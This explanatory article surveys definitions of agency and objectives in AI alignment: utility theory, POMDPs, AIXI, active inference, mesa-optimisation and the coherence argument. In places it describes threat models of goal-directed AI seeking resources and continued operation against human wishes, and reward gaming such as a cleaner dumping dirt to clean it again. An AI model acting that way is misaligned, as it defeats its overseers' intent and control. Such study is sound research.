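# What an agent is in AI alignment, and whether it needs a clearly defined objective

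## What the word agent covers, and three senses of having an objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent in the broadest sense is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of its writing assumes that powerful AI systems will be agents in a stronger sense, with objectives of their own. A common argument that advanced AI is dangerous depends on this assumption. It holds that a system with a goal will seek money, computing power and continued operation, even against human wishes, because these help with almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a detailed version, in which the worrying goals are those that apply over long timeframes, large scales or wide ranges of tasks.

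How much such an argument proves depends on how its premise defines "agent" and "goal". Household appliances meet a loose definition, so the premise is easy to grant, but very little then follows about seizing resources. More follows from a strict definition, but someone has to show that a particular AI system meets it. It is a mistake to establish the premise using the loose definition and then draw a conclusion that requires the strict one.

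### A vacuum cleaner and two squares

Four terms recur throughout the subject. A toy example from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook, is enough to introduce them. A robot vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares, A and B. Its sensors register which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. The environment is everything outside the cleaner: the squares, the dirt, and the fact that sucking removes dirt. The policy is the rule that determines the cleaner's action, or the probability of each action, given everything it has observed. One short policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

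A reward function gives a score at each step. Suppose it awards one point for every clean square at each of 1,000 steps. If both squares start dirty and the cleaner starts on A, the short policy collects 1,998 points, the most any policy can. Now deduct a point for every move. The same policy keeps shuttling between two clean squares and finishes with 1,000 points, while a cleaner that stopped once both squares were clean would finish with 1,997. This is why Russell and Norvig insist that nobody can call a policy rational without naming the measure of success. They also warn that the measure is easy to get wrong. If the designer rewards the amount of dirt sucked up, the best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it again.

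A utility function assigns a number to each whole outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Summing rewards is one way to get such a number. Two cleaners might earn the same total reward, one by doing a mediocre job all day and the other by cleaning energetically between long breaks. A utility function over whole histories can still rank either cleaner's day above the other. An expected utility maximiser is a system that chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

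### Who or what counts

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce its effects. This covers humans, robots, software agents and thermostats, all of which Roli lists in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on their book. Even a pocket calculator qualifies, as an agent that "chooses" to display 4 after someone types in 2 + 2. Russell and Norvig accept this but add that such an analysis would hardly help anyone understand a calculator. They describe their notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization".

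The textbook reserves the term "rational agent" for an agent that, for every sequence of observations, selects the action with the best expected score on the performance measure, given those observations and its built-in knowledge. The designer sets this measure. Kaj_Sotala, Alex_Altair and Ruby instead give the rational agent its own utility function in *Agent*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Their agent forms beliefs about its surroundings, predicts what each available action would lead to, and picks the action with the highest utility.

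The vacuum cleaner shows that these definitions differ. Under the original scoring, its short policy is rational by the textbook's standard because no other policy has a higher expected score. But the program is not a rational agent by the wiki's standard, because it doesn't evaluate consequences and, as Russell and Norvig put it, "has no idea what its utility function is". The wiki page also gives the sensors-and-actuators definition, and in 2020 Ruby left a note there doubting that the site's several pages on agents were consistent.

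The difference matters to an old dispute on the same page, over whether people could build a very intelligent AI that is just a tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that they could not, because any intelligence has to select correct beliefs from a much larger space of incorrect ones and is therefore an agent. Selecting beliefs may well count as a kind of action, but it is much less clear that it implies having a utility function over the state of the world, which the argument for danger requires.

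Philosophers usually mean something narrower still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson and treats agency as the capacity for intentional action, which it ties closely to acting for reasons. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is something you did only because the same event was intentional under another description, turning on the light. Davidson's theory adds that mental states such as a desire and a belief must cause the movement in the right way. He also held that only creatures with language have such states, which leaves very few agents. Other philosophers find this too demanding for simple organisms. Some allow a more basic agency without mental representations (Barandiaran and colleagues call theirs "minimal agency"), and Daniel Dennett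 ties being an agent to whether treating a thing as having beliefs and desires helps predict its behavior.

Software companies have added their own definitions. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) quotes two of them. The AI developer Anthropic defines agents as systems where language models direct their own processes and use of tools, while the software firm LangChain requires only that a language model decide the control flow of an application. Bent instead proposes three minimum requirements, which a basic chatbot does not meet: an agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions.

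Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, instead emphasizes whether the system works out its course of action while running. Foster's slogan is "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." An automated trading system may run for months without human help, but it only carries out strategies that analysts wrote beforehand.

### Agency by degrees

Several authors have given up on a yes-or-no answer. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate harms, and for that purpose it was enough to say what makes a system more of an agent than another. They named four characteristics, each a matter of degree:

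- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

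Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues do not think acting without supervision is enough for agency. Many factory robots run for long periods with no operator, but the paper does not consider them agentic because everything they do stays within the intended task.

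Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, so in *The AI Agent Index* they used these four characteristics from Chan and colleagues to decide which products belonged in a public database. They left out systems without meaningfully more agency than the chatbot ChatGPT-4o and ended up with 67 entries. For the next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the criteria to autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality, and required all four. They set working thresholds for these criteria. For instance, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. They also screened for public interest, market value and general usefulness, and thirty systems qualified.

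Neither team claims to have settled what an agent is. Staufer and colleagues add that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and imply no human-like intentions. So a place in the Index is good evidence of what a product can do with little supervision, but no evidence about whether anything inside it encodes a goal.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* takes a system's internal processes into account and scores systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system is minimally goal-directed if it reaches certain states in many different situations and maintains them when disturbed, so that assigning it a goal helps to predict it. Bacteria and chess engines qualify, but calculators do not. Autonomy is the ability to start acting unprompted and, at higher levels, to rely on learning more than on built-in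 knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without others' help, and planning requires a learned sensitivity to what will be useful later. Intentionality is close to the philosophers' standard conception and requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and to endorse or revise them.

Dung requires an agent to be at least minimally goal-directed, so a robot that moves entirely at random is not an agent, however independent it is. Systems that meet this requirement often can't be put in a single ranking, because one has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

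Richard Ngo wrote his list of six traits with a specific danger in mind, AI systems that seek influence as a means to large goals. Self-awareness is understanding that one is part of the world and affects it. Planning is considering a wide range of courses of action, including long ones, and consequentialism is choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. Scale is sensitivity to effects far away or far in the future. Coherence is internal unity behind the chosen plan, and flexibility is the ability to change the plan as circumstances change. A calculator probably has none of these traits, while a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little consequentialism.

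| What the criterion concerns | Chan and colleagues | Dung | Ngo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | goal-directedness | goal-directedness | consequentialism |
| Looking ahead | long-term planning | planning | planning, scale |
| Independence from people | underspecification, directness of impact | autonomy, efficacy | none |
| Learning and adjustment | none | part of autonomy | flexibility |
| Inner organisation | none | intentionality | self-awareness, coherence |

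The table has gaps because each author had a different aim. Chan and colleagues were concerned with harms from deployed systems, where having a person check the output matters greatly. Ngo's traits describe a kind of thinking, which a system could have even if people supervised its every action. A product could therefore rank high on one list and low on another, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

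### Given, attributed and represented objectives

All of these accounts mention goals, but "having an objective" has at least three senses. A given objective is a goal that a designer or user has stated for the system. An attributed objective is a goal that an observer assigns to the system because it fits the system's behaviour. A represented objective is a goal encoded inside the system that helps produce its behaviour. Much of the dispute over whether AI systems have goals comes from confusing these three senses.

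*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the same distinctions for trained programs. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects one program over another. It is narrower than a given objective, which can also be an instruction typed by a user. The training criterion may fail to capture what the designers intended. The behavioural objective is the reward function that the observed behaviour best serves, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. The mesa-objective (from the Greek for "below") is the objective that the trained program itself uses, if it searches among options.

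They use a maze to show how these can differ. Training rewards a program for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then fit its behaviour equally well. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would distinguish the two.

Almost anything can be said to have an objective. Hubinger and colleagues concede that even a brick or a bottle cap arguably has one, which is to behave exactly as it does, but that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for something that would do so.

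Represented objectives are harder to define because authors disagree on how explicitly a system must encode them. Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann require only that the system consistently select behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to a favoured set of outcomes, and they allow the predictions and the goal to be implicit in a network's weights. Their clear example is PlaNet, which learns one model of how its world changes and another of how much reward each state brings. It generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results.

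A chess program can have a different objective in each sense. Its given objective is to win. Dennett heard a programmer attribute another objective to a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program stated that aim. Cummins (1986) explains in *Inexplicit Information* how this could happen. Suppose the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, because the programmer had the middle and end of the game in mind, the program will turn to the queen too soon, since few opening moves are aggressive. The program does represent the position on the board and, in most designs, a score for each position it considers. Cummins thinks it is wrong to say that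 such a program believes it should bring out its queen, however well that description predicts its play.

A thermostat's given and attributed objectives are the same. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and keeping the room at 20 degrees is the goal that best fits what it does. Whether it also has a represented objective depends on the standard. The setting is physically present in the device and helps control the heater, but a simple thermostat doesn't predict how the heater will affect the room, so it fails Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's test.

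The remaining combinations occur in people. An employee may receive a sales target and ignore it, so the objective is given but neither represented nor attributed. Someone else may spend years wanting and planning to leave a marriage without showing it. That goal is represented, but an observer would have no reason to attribute it. A person has no designer. The nearest thing is evolution, which selects for genetic fitness, and Hubinger and colleagues use the decision not to have children as a possible example of how far human goals can depart from that.

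### Six test cases

The definitions in the sections that follow meet the same set of cases:

- A stone has effects on other things, but nobody predicts it better by giving it a goal. A definition that admits stones is probably too wide.
- A thermostat responds to its surroundings and holds one quantity steady, by a mechanism simple enough to understand completely.
- A network trained to play the board game Go has an unambiguous given objective and acts only on a board.
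- A trained program that no longer learns goes on acting after its training has ended. Hubinger and colleagues note that its output from then on no longer depends on the base objective, while Russell and Norvig expect a rational agent to keep learning wherever its built-in knowledge falls short.
- A language model produces text. Dung holds that the goal of accurate text prediction is the best one to attribute to it, whereas Foster counts the bare model as a stateless device and reserves "agent" for a model that runs in a loop, with a memory and tools.
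- A person is the most familiar agent there is, and often falls short of Ngo's coherence, with conflicting goals or goals that change over a lifetime.

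## The agent as a maximiser of expected utility

The strictest of the common definitions comes from economics, where an agent is something whose choices maximise expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundation for this idea in their 1944 book on game theory. They proved, without assuming anything about utility, that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey four axioms chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function.

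### Four axioms about gambles

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of a finite set of outcomes a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. If L and M are lotteries, pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that yields L with probability p and M otherwise. A lottery with several stages counts as the same thing as a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Write L ≽ M if the agent finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M if it finds L strictly better, and L ~ M if it finds them equally good. The axioms hold for all lotteries L, M and N:

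- completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- transitivity: the ranking never runs in a circle. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- continuity: for anything ranked between a better and a worse lottery, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

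The strength of the completeness axiom depends on what counts as a preference. If an agent prefers whatever it picks, its preferences are automatically complete, since it has to pick something. The axiom is much less obvious if a preference is a judgement about what is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

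Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that an agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it. According to the entry, many people who feel that they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

The theorem needs independence to hold in both directions between the original lotteries and the mixtures, but the encyclopedia states it only from the lotteries to the mixtures. A gambler who prefers any chance of a prize to no chance, but doesn't care how big the chance is, satisfies this one-way version and the other three axioms. Yet no utility function fits these preferences, because if the prize has more utility than nothing, a certain prize must have more expected utility than an even chance of it. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) adds the missing requirement by stating independence separately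 for strict preference and for indifference. The gambler strictly prefers the prize to nothing, and mixing each with an equal chance of the prize should preserve that preference, so the gambler should strictly prefer the certain prize to the even chance.

Whether a rational agent must obey the axioms is a separate dispute, and people often break independence in experiments. The theorem concerns what follows if an agent does obey them. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome o a number, such that

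L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o)u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)u(o),

where L(o) is the probability that L yields o, and each sum runs over all outcomes.

### Three holidays

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, for a holiday. Cardiff, the best outcome, gets a utility of 1, and Amsterdam, the worst, gets 0. Continuity guarantees that the traveller would find some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 70 per cent chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.7.

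The agent now has a choice between two lotteries. L gives Cardiff with probability 0.3, Bangkok with 0.5 and Amsterdam with 0.2. M gives Cardiff with probability 0.6 and Amsterdam with 0.4.

- Expected utility of L: 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65
- Expected utility of M: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

The axioms imply that the traveller must prefer L. By independence, we can replace Bangkok in L with the gamble that is equally good. L then gives a 65 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 35 per cent chance of Amsterdam, while M gives a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff. Only these two cities remain, so independence favours the lottery with the higher chance of the better one. The general proof for a finite set of outcomes works the same way. Every lottery is as good as one that gives some chance of the best outcome and otherwise gives the worst, and that chance is its expected utility.

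The function u is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Replacing it with au + b, where a is greater than zero, leaves every ranking the same. For example, setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 3.8, and L still ranks above M, by 3.6 to 3.4. Squaring the original numbers, however, can change the ranking of lotteries. The cities stay in order, at 0, 0.49 and 1, but L drops to 0.545, which puts it below M. The numbers therefore measure how large one gap is compared with another, but not how much the traveller cares in absolute terms. A second traveller with the same function might dislike all three cities and dislike Cardiff least.

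### Describing preferences and storing a utility function

The theorem establishes only that u exists, not that the agent stores u or consults it when choosing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as whatever quantity gives the right answers when averaged. A machine could look up which lottery to pick from each menu in a long table, satisfy the axioms on every menu in the table, and contain no utilities. In the terms of the previous section, the theorem supplies an attributed objective.

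Inferring a represented objective from this requires a further premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the Reality Condition. The condition is that if a utility function can represent a person, the person really has those utilities and the matching degrees of belief. Several philosophers reject it because the same preferences also fit a description in which the person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the person maximises something other than expected utility. Defenders can stipulate that having a utility function just means having the right preferences, but they must then explain why this description is better than its rivals. They can also reply that the correct description depends on facts beyond the preferences, but they must then say which facts.

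If a system's preferences over all lotteries obey the axioms, the utility function u predicts every choice it makes between them, whatever mechanism produces those choices. But nobody observes every choice. An engineer who fits a utility function to a thousand observed choices still has to guess what the system will do in an unfamiliar case, and that can depend heavily on the mechanism.

### Acting when part of the world is hidden

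In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, which is seldom true of real decisions. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. If you would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads more likely, and Savage's axioms extend that reasoning to give every event a single probability. But the theorem requires the agent to have preferences about very strange acts, such as one that brings bliss to everyone in every state of the world, including states in which a meteor has wiped out humanity.

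For an agent that acts again and again, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets it out as follows. At each step the world is in a state z that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation x, which is a noisy and incomplete sign of z, and takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state that depends on z, on a and on chance. The agent's world-model has two parts: p(x | z), the probability of each observation in each state, and T(z′ | z, a), the probability of each next state. Its belief q is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Each step has three parts:

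1. Predict. Carry the old belief forward through the last action: q̄ₜ(z) = Σ T(z | z′, aₜ₋₁) qₜ₋₁(z′), summed over the possible previous states z′.
2. Update. Multiply by the probability of what came in, then rescale so that the total is one: qₜ(z) ∝ p(xₜ | z) q̄ₜ(z). This is Bayes's rule.
3. Act. Follow the policy with the highest expected value of u(τ), where τ is the complete history of states, observations and actions.

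Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner from the previous section has an unreliable dirt sensor. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that its square is dirty, then waits one step, during which a clean square gets dirty with probability 0.25. The predicted chance of dirt is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The sensor reads "dirty" 90 per cent of the time on a dirty square and 20 per cent of the time on a clean one. A "dirty" reading therefore raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75 per cent, and a "clean" reading lowers it to about 8 per cent. If removing dirt earns three points and sucking uses up one, sucking gains 1.25 points on average after a "dirty" reading and loses about 0.8 points after a "clean" one.

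A full solution also accounts for how each action affects later steps, including what the agent will learn. An expected utility maximiser values information, such as a second sensor reading, only because it might change what the agent does next. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent will still always seek free evidence that might affect its decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

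The agent's fixed policy includes the rule for updating its beliefs. A trained program that no longer learns can therefore fully qualify as a maximiser of expected utility, as long as it has memory to store its beliefs. The agent can also be uncertain about how the world works, because the modeller can treat the unknown laws as part of the hidden state.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, turn the model into a test for agency. They take a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs, and try to interpret each internal state as a belief. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes's rule requires and the outputs are the best actions given those beliefs and some reward. An agent is the machine together with the interpretation. The hidden states and the goal are part of the interpretation and need no physical counterpart, and the machine's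 model may be quite wrong about its surroundings.

This definition is permissive enough to count the stone as an agent. The stone can be interpreted as having one belief, which never changes because its inputs carry no information, and one available action, which is therefore optimal. A thermostat qualifies less trivially, since it can be interpreted as having a belief about the temperature that follows its sensor and a reward for staying near 20 degrees. Requiring perfect rationality therefore does not by itself exclude simple objects, and it may exclude more interesting ones. Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating and exactly optimal action, so a strong Go program that sometimes errs could fail the test if its objective is taken to be winning at Go, as its designers intended.

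### AIXI, the ideal limit

The POMDP does not specify where the world-model comes from. AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, addresses this by starting with every computable model at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, uses AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence.

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer could simulate. Each begins with a weight that shrinks exponentially with its complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces it, so ten extra bits of program cut the weight about a thousandfold. AIXI's prediction is the weighted average over all of them:

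ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), summed over every environment ν,

where the e's are percepts, the a's are actions and w(ν) is the weight of ν. As percepts arrive, Bayes's rule moves weight away from environments that predicted them badly. To choose an action, AIXI searches the tree of possible futures, averaging over percepts and taking the maximum over its own later actions, and selects the action with the highest expected total of discounted future reward. Its utility function is that discounted sum. It also explores without any special instruction to do so, since finding out how the world works often raises later reward, and it stops once more knowledge would not pay.

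AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may still do better in any single environment. For example, a program built with the rules of chess could easily beat AIXI in AIXI's first few games.

However, nobody can run it. Computing the weighted average exactly requires knowing what every possible program eventually outputs, and no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever output anything more. Running more programs for longer raises the estimated probability towards the true one, but nobody can tell how far below it the estimate still is.

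Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that there is not even a program whose successive guesses eventually settle on AIXI's choice. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and detecting the tie is too hard, even though either action would do. The other is that the usual definition of long-run value assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter got around both obstacles by changing the definition of value and accepting actions within a small margin of the best. Guesses at this near-optimal agent's choices do eventually settle, but an observer never knows whether they already have. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* instead describes an agent meant to match any program that runs within a given time limit, using a constant multiple of that time per step. According to Genewein and colleagues, algorithms that approximate AIXI are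 still impractical.

Incomputability also prevents AIXI from modelling itself as a part of the world that its actions could alter or destroy. AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable worlds, so none of them contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues (2025) have extended the theory to agents inside their environment.

It is uncertain how much we can learn about real systems from AIXI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text can count as a limited approximation of the part of AIXI that makes predictions. They leave open how far today's agents, with their added tools and further training, also approximate the part that plans.

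### Active inference, where the goal is a probability distribution

Exact belief updating is expensive even in modest problems, because the rescaling step needs a sum over every possible hidden state. Active inference, an account of perception and action from theoretical neuroscience, starts with an agent that can't afford this. It limits the agent to a manageable family of beliefs and selects the one with the lowest variational free energy:

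F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ exact belief) − log p(x).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The surprise of an observation x is −log p(x), which is large when the agent thought x unlikely. If the family contains every possible belief, the result is Bayes's rule again.

The more unusual step concerns goals. In place of a utility function, the agent has a goal distribution g, which gives the probability with which it "should" receive each observation. Levine gives the example of a creature whose g heavily favours being at 37°C. Getting cold would then count as a surprise, so the creature dresses more warmly. The agent scores each policy π by its expected free energy, and lower is better:

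G(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ), with both sums over time steps t.

The goal term, E[−log g(xₜ)], is the average surprise of future observations measured against g. The information term, I(zₜ; xₜ), is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation, or how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about the state. A good policy leads to observations that are probable under g and that reduce this uncertainty. If all observations are equally probable under g, only the information term matters, and the agent acts like a scientist picking the most informative experiment. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) connects this case with the statistical theory of optimal experimental design.

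Many papers write the formula as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity is how unpredictable observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) includes a proof that the two forms are equal. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) uses a variant in which the preferences are over hidden states instead of observations.

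If the utility of a history is the sum of log g(xₜ) over its observations, the goal term is expected utility with the sign reversed. An agent without the information term is therefore a von Neumann–Morgenstern maximiser, as *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) observes. An agent with the information term ranks policies the same way if that term is equal for every policy. This is true, for example, when observations fully reveal the state and the agent is certain of each policy's outcome, which follows from the steps in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021).

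Complete visibility does not by itself make an active inference agent choose as a utility maximiser would. Suppose an agent sees everything, and g gives "warm" a probability of 0.8 and "cold" 0.2. One policy keeps the agent warm for certain, and another keeps it warm 80 per cent of the time. A utility maximiser with utility log g picks certain warmth. The active inference agent picks the gamble, because its results match g exactly and score 0, while certain warmth scores 0.22, and lower is better. If the utility difference between warm and cold is multiplied by five, g changes to about 0.999 and 0.001. Certain warmth then scores 0.001 and the gamble 0.89, so the active inference agent picks certain warmth. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory the multiplication changes nothing, since the unit of utility is arbitrary, but in active inference it changes behaviour, because it sets how much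 weight the goal gets relative to information.

Unlike a utility maximiser, an active inference agent might also give something up to learn a fact that could never affect its choices. Levine sees valuing information directly as a substitute that takes less computation than the long planning a utility maximiser uses to work out how useful information is. Standard active inference simplifies planning in another way too. According to *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), it scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can't represent a plan such as "check the sensor, then suck only if it reads dirty".

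The goal term is also limited, as Levine notes, to utilities that add up over time and depend on observations alone. If a cleaner's g favours "clean" readings, a sensor stuck on "clean" satisfies the goal term as well as a clean floor does. The information term counts against the stuck sensor, which reveals nothing about the floor, but a strong enough preference for "clean" readings would outweigh that term. A utility function over whole histories, including hidden states, can rank a clean floor above a stuck sensor.

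The best-known objection to this approach, called the dark room, is that an agent that aims to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing is easier to predict. Animals don't live like this. The objection succeeds against an agent that measures surprise by its own predictions, but an agent that minimises expected free energy measures it by g. Suppose g gives darkness a probability of 0.01. Each step in the room then adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the agent's expected free energy and teaches it nothing, so it will leave for almost anywhere else.

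That reply works only because g already disfavours darkness. If g favoured dark and quiet, the agent would return to the room under the same formula, unless it expected to learn enough elsewhere. Prediction alone cannot supply the goal, so active inference must be given a g, just as utility theory must be given a u.

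## Whether consistent choice forces an agent to have an objective

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents whose preferences obey four axioms, but it leaves open whether an advanced AI system would obey them. Many writers on AI risk think it would. An agent that breaks the axioms can end up giving things away for nothing, and they expect a very capable system to notice this and stop. The usual name for this line of thought is the coherence argument. With the conclusion that matters for safety added, it has four steps:

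1. If no utility function fits an agent's preferences, the agent will in some situations follow a dominated strategy. Such a strategy is worse than another available one in some way the agent cares about, and better in no way.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will fit the preferences of sufficiently advanced AI, which will act as if maximising its expected value.
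4. So sufficiently advanced AI will be goal-directed. It will steer the world towards particular outcomes, and will seek resources in order to do so.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a reason to think that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies. If people could see that a system much smarter than themselves was following one, the system could see it too, though it might not change course if doing so wasn't worth the trouble. Shah disputes the further inference that an agent has a goal because it maximises some utility function.

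### A trader with three kinds of fruit

The simplest agent that no utility function fits has circular preferences. Suppose a trader prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and would pay a penny each time to get the fruit they prefer. A utility function would have to rank the apple above the banana, the banana above the cherry, and the cherry above the apple, which is impossible.

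The trader starts with an apple, and a dealer offers three swaps:

- a cherry for the apple and a penny
- a banana for the cherry and a penny
- an apple for the banana and a penny.

The trader accepts each one and ends up with an apple again and three fewer pennies, and the dealer can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump.

A trader that thinks ahead can escape this series of swaps if refusing one ends the dealing. It foresees that if it took the banana, it would then pay to get the apple back. Taking the banana therefore amounts to swapping its cherry for an apple, which it doesn't want to do. So it keeps the cherry, having paid one penny for a fruit it prefers to the apple.

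But the dealer can catch this trader too, with different offers. The trader again starts with an apple, and accepting any offer ends the dealing. The dealer will first offer to leave for a penny, then to swap the apple for a banana, and then to swap it for a cherry. The trader would accept the cherry if it got that far, so the banana offer is a choice between a banana and a cherry, and it would take the banana. The first offer is therefore a choice between paying a penny to keep the apple and ending up with a banana, and the trader pays the penny. It could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing every offer.

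Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes sequences of offers designed to exploit agents that violate any of the four axioms, even though the agents know every offer in advance. This makes a serious case that at least some incoherent preferences lead to certain loss, even for an agent that plans well.

### A robot that only twitches

Maximising the expected value of some utility function doesn't imply that an advanced AI has a goal, because Shah shows how to construct such a function for any behaviour. The function assigns 1 to every complete history of observations and actions in which the system does what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other history.

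One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose that each second its arm either jerks or stays still, according to a list of random numbers fixed at the factory, and that the list gives jerk, still, jerk for the first three seconds. If a utility function assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven possible sequences, the robot gets the highest possible score. Chance events such as the weather don't change what the arm does, so the robot's expected utility is still 1.

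Shah's own formula is slightly different. It gives the system a point for each step at which it does what it would in fact do. That works for a robot that runs forever, but not for one whose movements affect how long it lasts. Suppose the jerk in the third second shakes the battery loose, while staying still for that second would let the robot run for ten. The robot jerks and ends with 3 points, but it would have got 9 by staying still once and then following the list again. This robot doesn't maximise its points, so only the version that scores whole histories fits it. The difference matters because a machine that did maximise the points would have a reason to protect its battery, whereas this robot just jerks and stops.

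Nobody can exploit the robot either, since it has no use for anything a dealer could offer. The same is true of another of Shah's examples, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both machines maximise a utility function without being dangerous, so maximising one is not enough to make a system dangerous.

One could object that the argument was about intelligent systems, and neither machine is intelligent. Shah replies that a system could contain an excellent world-model that had no influence on what it did. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, so anyone who relies on it is no longer arguing from coherence alone.

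The construction supplies only an attributed objective, and a useless one, since an observer has to know what the robot will do before writing the function down. By contrast, Shah expects a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to represent it explicitly.

Shah also points out that one of the classic papers on AI risk, Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, reasons in the opposite direction. Omohundro starts by defining an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them, and then argues that such a system will turn itself into a utility maximiser.

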